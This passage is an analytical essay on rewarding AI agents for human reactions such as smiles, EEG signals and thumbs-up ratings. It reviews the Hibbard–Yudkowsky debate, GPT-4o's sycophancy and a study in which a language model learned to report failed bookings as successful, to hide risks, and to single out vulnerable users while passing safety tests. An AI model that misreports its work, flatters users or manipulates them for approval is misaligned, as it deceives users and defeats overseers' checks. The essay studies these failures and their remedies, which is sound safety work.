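The strongest case for brain feedback is that it could help people who can't easily click. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually paralyses the muscles, including those used for speech, but many patients can still think clearly. Even one unreliable yes-or-no answer could be valuable to them. An image generator could keep proposing pictures until the patient was satisfied, without her having to describe what was wrong with each one.

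Zhang and colleagues designed their interface for such people but tested it only on healthy people. Their decoder also relied on the button press to choose which two seconds of EEG to analyse. A user who can't press a button would need a decoder timed from the appearance of the image and another way to give her answers for calibration.

For her, EEG should be compared with an eye tracker rather than a keyboard, because many people with ALS can still control their eyes and use a tracker to select letters or answer yes or no. EEG would be most useful to those who can no longer do this reliably. Mistakes matter more for them, because they have few ways to object when the system accepts the wrong picture. Requiring two readings to approve a picture would help if their errors were independent. If each reading were right 80% of the time, the chance of wrongly accepting a bad picture would fall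 from 20% to 4%, but the chance of accepting a good one straight away would also fall, from 80% to 64%.

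## Rewarding the reaction instead of the judgement behind it

An agent rewarded when a person smiles will learn to do whatever makes the person smile, even if that has little to do with its task. Researchers were debating this danger years before anyone used facial expressions to train an agent to drive a simulated taxi.

### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested a way to make very intelligent machines care about people. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more complex machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were unhappy. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and their reward could include measures such as health and wealth.

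Hibbard warned against reducing people's happiness to a single number. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since that would raise the average. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and helps whichever one needs it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in 2003 that the idea would fail for a different reason. He thought a machine could satisfy its goal with a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins, and would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to do so. Hibbard replied in his email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that an intelligent machine would have a detailed model of the world, in which happiness goes with family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with drug addiction. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his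 wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

This reply doesn't answer the objection, because a model of the world helps an agent predict what its actions will lead to but doesn't change what it is rewarded for. If the reward is happy expressions over many years, a better model would help the agent find a longer-lasting drug. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as about how she sounds, but an agent rewarded only for how she sounds would not care about her.

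### The tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky returned to the proposal in a book chapter he circulated in 2006, asking whether a machine trained to recognise smiles would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile and then fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

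In his email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) and the messages that followed, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and putting them in the categories people intended. Suppose the training pictures show smiling people, labelled as good, and dogs, cats and boats, labelled as bad. The rules "a smiling person" and "anything with an upturned mouth" both fit every label. They give different results only for things that weren't in the training pictures, such as a tiny smiley face. An intelligent machine would distinguish the smiley face from a person, but its reward might still depend on the upturned mouth. Nobody would correct this early on, because the machine would still be too weak to make tiny smiley faces.

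Hibbard's second reply (2006) was that people largely agree about what a human being is, and a machine rewarded for matching that consensus would learn it. In 2004 he had already changed his proposal so that machines would keep relearning what happiness looks like, guided by people's agreement. He rejected the permanent, built-in recogniser he had proposed in 2001, though he wasn't sure it would inevitably have led to disaster. Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same problem, because a machine could also manufacture signs of agreement, for example by building tiny speakers that chirp "Good job!"

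Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard. He argued that a highly intelligent machine would know that its reasoning and design could be faulty, and would treat its programmers' protests as evidence of a fault. If it had to check with them before acting, it couldn't start by rewiring their brains to make them agree.

That is a good argument about a machine for which checking is a fixed rule. But Yudkowsky was describing a machine that tries to maximise its programmers' satisfaction, for which their agreement is just another thing to produce. In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, he also makes an argument that doesn't depend on any mistake about categories. He points out that even if the machine excluded every tiny picture and doll, it would still try to make as many real smiling faces as possible.

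### What Hibbard conceded

By 2008 Hibbard had replaced happy expressions with "long-term life satisfaction" as what a machine should value. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that this idea was also wrong, because a machine could earn more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He described this as one case of a general problem with RL that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already identified.

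He still rejected the claim that his machine would have filled the galaxy with smiling faces, but said that this no longer mattered now that he had admitted a real error of his own. The error he admitted is more serious, because it applies even to a machine that recognises satisfaction perfectly.

### Three kinds of undeserved reward

To clarify the dispute, the table separates three ways an agent can earn a good reaction without doing good work. Its example is a household robot that is supposed to wash the dishes.

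| Failure | What the robot does | Would perfect reading of feelings prevent it? | Would perfect reading of judgements prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling the decoder | Changes the lighting so that the software detects a smile | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the person's state | Makes its owner laugh and leaves the dishes dirty | No | Yes |
| Making the person easy to please | Lowers her standards until one clean plate delights her | No | No |

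The tiny faces belong in the first row and the euphoria drug in the second. Hibbard's concession covers the third.

An agent can fool a decoder without being superintelligent or intending to deceive anyone. For example, an agent rewarded by the software that wrongly classified van Elburg and colleagues' passengers as happy could learn to brake hard, though better software would fix this.

Better software would not help with the second failure. Suppose a camera scores the smile of the robot's owner from 0 to 1 every minute for 20 minutes. If the robot washes the dishes, she scores 0.1 for 19 minutes, then 1 when she sees the clean kitchen. If it juggles the plates instead, she averages 0.5.

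washing: 19 × 0.1 + 1 = 2.9

juggling: 20 × 0.5 = 10

A robot rewarded only for smiles will learn to juggle instead of wash the dishes. She really is amused, so the camera's reading is correct, but if asked she would say that she wanted clean dishes. If the programmer adds 10 points for clean dishes and multiplies the smile score by a weight, α, washing earns 10 + 2.9α and juggling earns 10α. Juggling still earns more if α is above 10 / 7.1, or about 1.4.

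Lowering someone's standards takes longer to increase reward. Suppose a robot's good work earns 0.5 points a day from its owner's smiles. The robot could instead work badly for five days, earning 0.2 a day, until she expects so little that ordinary work earns 0.8. Over a week, this earns 2.6 points, compared with 3.5 for steady good work. The totals are equal at ten days, and over 30 days it earns 21, compared with 15, as long as her expectations stay low. An algorithm that maximises reward over months would have an incentive to work badly for those five days, but one like TAMER, which considers only the feedback for its next action, would not.

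*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal definition of such incentives. It compares how a person's reward function would develop under the agent's policy, π, with how it would develop if the agent did nothing:

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

Here ξ is the series of reward functions the person has over time. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if this inequality holds for every policy optimal under the objective. The definition covers both harmful and helpful influence. For example, a tutor that gets a child to enjoy fractions changes what the child finds rewarding.

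### Is a brain signal closer to what people value?

A brain recording might reveal a reaction that a polite smile hides, but an agent trained on the brain's own reward signals would not necessarily be safer. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin (2021) asks whether human reward functions would be a good target for AI. A human reward function, in his sense, is a person's innate tendency to treat certain things, such as food, company and injury, as good or bad when learning what to value. We learn to value books, sports and particular friends through this tendency. Butlin judges the target by whether a life that scored highly on the reward function would be good for the person living it.

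There is some reason for optimism. If company is only highly rewarding when it comes from real relationships, a high-scoring life would include friends and family as well as plenty of food and little suffering. It might also include knowledge and achievement, because people seem to find learning rewarding in itself.

Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism:

- The brain generates its own reward signals from what it perceives. If those signals are what count, electrical stimulation of the brain could produce a high-reward life.
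- If reward is the same as pleasure, people would score highly in the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary Experience Machine, which provides a simulated life. Many philosophers think that such a life would not be good.
- People may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or nothing that fits the theory of RL at all. There would then be no single function to decode.

The optimistic case depends on rewards being tied to real things like friendship. An fMRI scanner or EEG cap records only the brain's response, so it can't distinguish a real friend from a convincing imitation. An agent trained on the recording can therefore be rewarded for triggering the response without the real thing, as brain stimulation does. Today's decoders also often fail to separate pleasure from wanting, surprise or effort.

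*Values, Valence, and Alignment* makes the stronger claim that the brain constructs our values by combining many separate valence signals. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues instead that valence represents how good or bad something seems. On his account, valence could misrepresent what is good, just as eyesight can misrepresent what is there.

The constructive theory has the same difficulty in practice, because its model calculates valence from the world as the person perceives it. Someone who wrongly believes her flight is booked would score as highly as someone with a ticket. The essay acknowledges that the theory depends on future neuroscience, and that the model describes a person's values at one moment but does not identify the best version of them.

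People's considered preferences can also conflict with what their reward system favours. A smoker trying to quit may get more reward from a cigarette than from a robot that refuses to buy her one, yet she wants the robot to refuse. Many people would also turn down a drug that kept them blissful for the rest of their lives.

A defender of valence could answer that the thought of lifelong drugged bliss is itself unpleasant, so valence does reflect the refusal. That may be true, but the result then depends on when we measure it, since a recording would count against the drug while she considers it and in its favour after the injection. Agents that learn from reactions to what they have done get the later kind of recording. If we want to know what she thinks of a plan beforehand, asking her is easier than recording her reaction. Even her answer may not settle what is good for her, and *Beyond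 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the common practice of defining human values as preferences.

### Training on users' approval

Language models provide the best evidence of what happens when an agent is rewarded for approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

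A small trial had suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The origin of flattery in language models is also disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers often blame RLHF, but one study found the same tendency in models before that training, while a later test did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. The paper also describes a test in which 11 models, in 48% of cases, supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user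 took.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of approval better. The researchers started with Llama 3, a small language model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play its users. They repeatedly collected positive and negative ratings from these simulated users and trained the model on them.

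In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned an error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead. In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and were programmed to enjoy it if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead and give good ratings later.

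The researchers then set up a therapy task in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating the other 98% appropriately. It did this even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference from the original model.

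These results bear on Hibbard's and Loosemore's argument that an intelligent machine wouldn't misunderstand what people want. Llama 3 almost always behaved well in most of the tasks before this training, so it already had some grasp of what a good answer was, but training on ratings still changed its behaviour. A model's understanding of what people mean by good service doesn't protect them if something else earns more reward.

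The experiment's main weakness is that the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that the task about harmful choices was unrealistic. The training also covered conversations of only one or two turns. Attempts with up to ten steps were unstable, so we can learn little from the experiment about slow changes in people's standards. But the harmful behaviour also appeared in larger models from a different family. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

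### What carries over to bodily signals

A camera or an EEG cap would probably miss the false booking too. The user is pleased because she believes she has a ticket, so she may well smile, and nothing should trigger an ErrP because she hasn't perceived an error. Measuring her reaction more accurately doesn't help, because the reaction is based on a false belief.

An agent trained on facial expressions or brain activity may also learn to target individuals. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can't exploit their individual weaknesses. But a decoder calibrated to one person gives the agent feedback on what that person reacts to.

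It's less clear whether bodily signals are easier or harder to exploit than ratings. Someone who knows that a robot is clowning around to please her can laugh and still press thumbs-down, but an agent that learns from her face would receive only the laugh. On the other hand, her face may show boredom when she presses thumbs-up out of politeness.

A noisy decoder slows learning, but it could still push an agent towards dramatic behaviour. Facial software matches people's own reports more often when their feelings are strong, so a joke or a near-accident may give a clearer signal than quiet approval of clean dishes.

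This remains conjecture, because most agents trained on bodily signals have been cursors, taxis and robot arms, which have few ways to influence a viewer. The closest evidence is milder. For example, Jaques and colleagues' sketching model drew smiling cats after training on smiles. Researchers could test the idea by giving a conversational agent a choice between finishing a task and entertaining the user. They could train one version on ratings and another on decoded reactions, then compare how often each finished the task.

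### Possible remedies

One remedy is to give more weight to what people think later. By the next morning, the dirty dishes would count against the juggling robot, and a traveller who reached the airport would discover that she had no ticket. However, a traveller whom the model had talked out of her trip might never know that the booking had failed. Later judgements also can't correct for a change in someone's standards, because that person would be judging by the new standards. Hibbard's "long-term life satisfaction" was an extreme version of this remedy, and his 2012 note explains why it fails.

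Another option is to use reactions only to decide which actions a person should review, and to base the reward on the review, so that the agent is not rewarded for a smile itself. Even a weak decoder is useful for this. If one action in ten is bad and only 29% of the decoder's flags are right, reviewing the flagged actions finds almost three times as many bad actions as reviewing the same number at random.

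But if people review only flagged actions, the agent can avoid penalties by hiding its mistakes, since people don't react to mistakes they don't see. Reviewing some unflagged actions as well would help, as long as the reviewers can see records such as the failed booking. The reviews are also explicit feedback, and the GPT-4o update and Williams and colleagues' experiment suggest that an agent can learn to exploit such feedback.

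Programmers can also limit the weight on reactions. In the dishwashing example, washing scores higher than juggling for any α below 1.4. But the robot might find a way to keep its owner's smile at 1 for the full 20 minutes, which would earn 20α. Washing would then score higher only if α were below 10 / 17.1, or about 0.58. A safe limit has to allow for the most the robot could earn from reactions, which may be far more than it earned in testing. Even then, the limit protects only what the task's reward measures. The robot will learn to frighten the cat if its owner laughs when the cat runs away and it still gets its 10 points for clean dishes.

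Filtering out bad training examples has limits too. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

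### Emotion recognition at work

Companies that want to pay annotators for their reactions may also face a legal obstacle in the European Union. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, even if workers consent. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about physiological characteristics, so it very probably covers EEG as well as video of a face. Its examples of emotions include satisfaction and amusement, which are close to what many of these decoders try to estimate. Detecting a smile is allowed if the system doesn't use it to infer an emotion, but a reward based on smiles would be hard to defend on those grounds. A decoder that detects only whether an annotator noticed an error is less clearly banned, because noticing an error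 isn't necessarily an emotion. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so many university experiments could continue, but a company using the same methods to train a commercial product would be taking a serious legal risk, which it could avoid by asking annotators to press a button instead.
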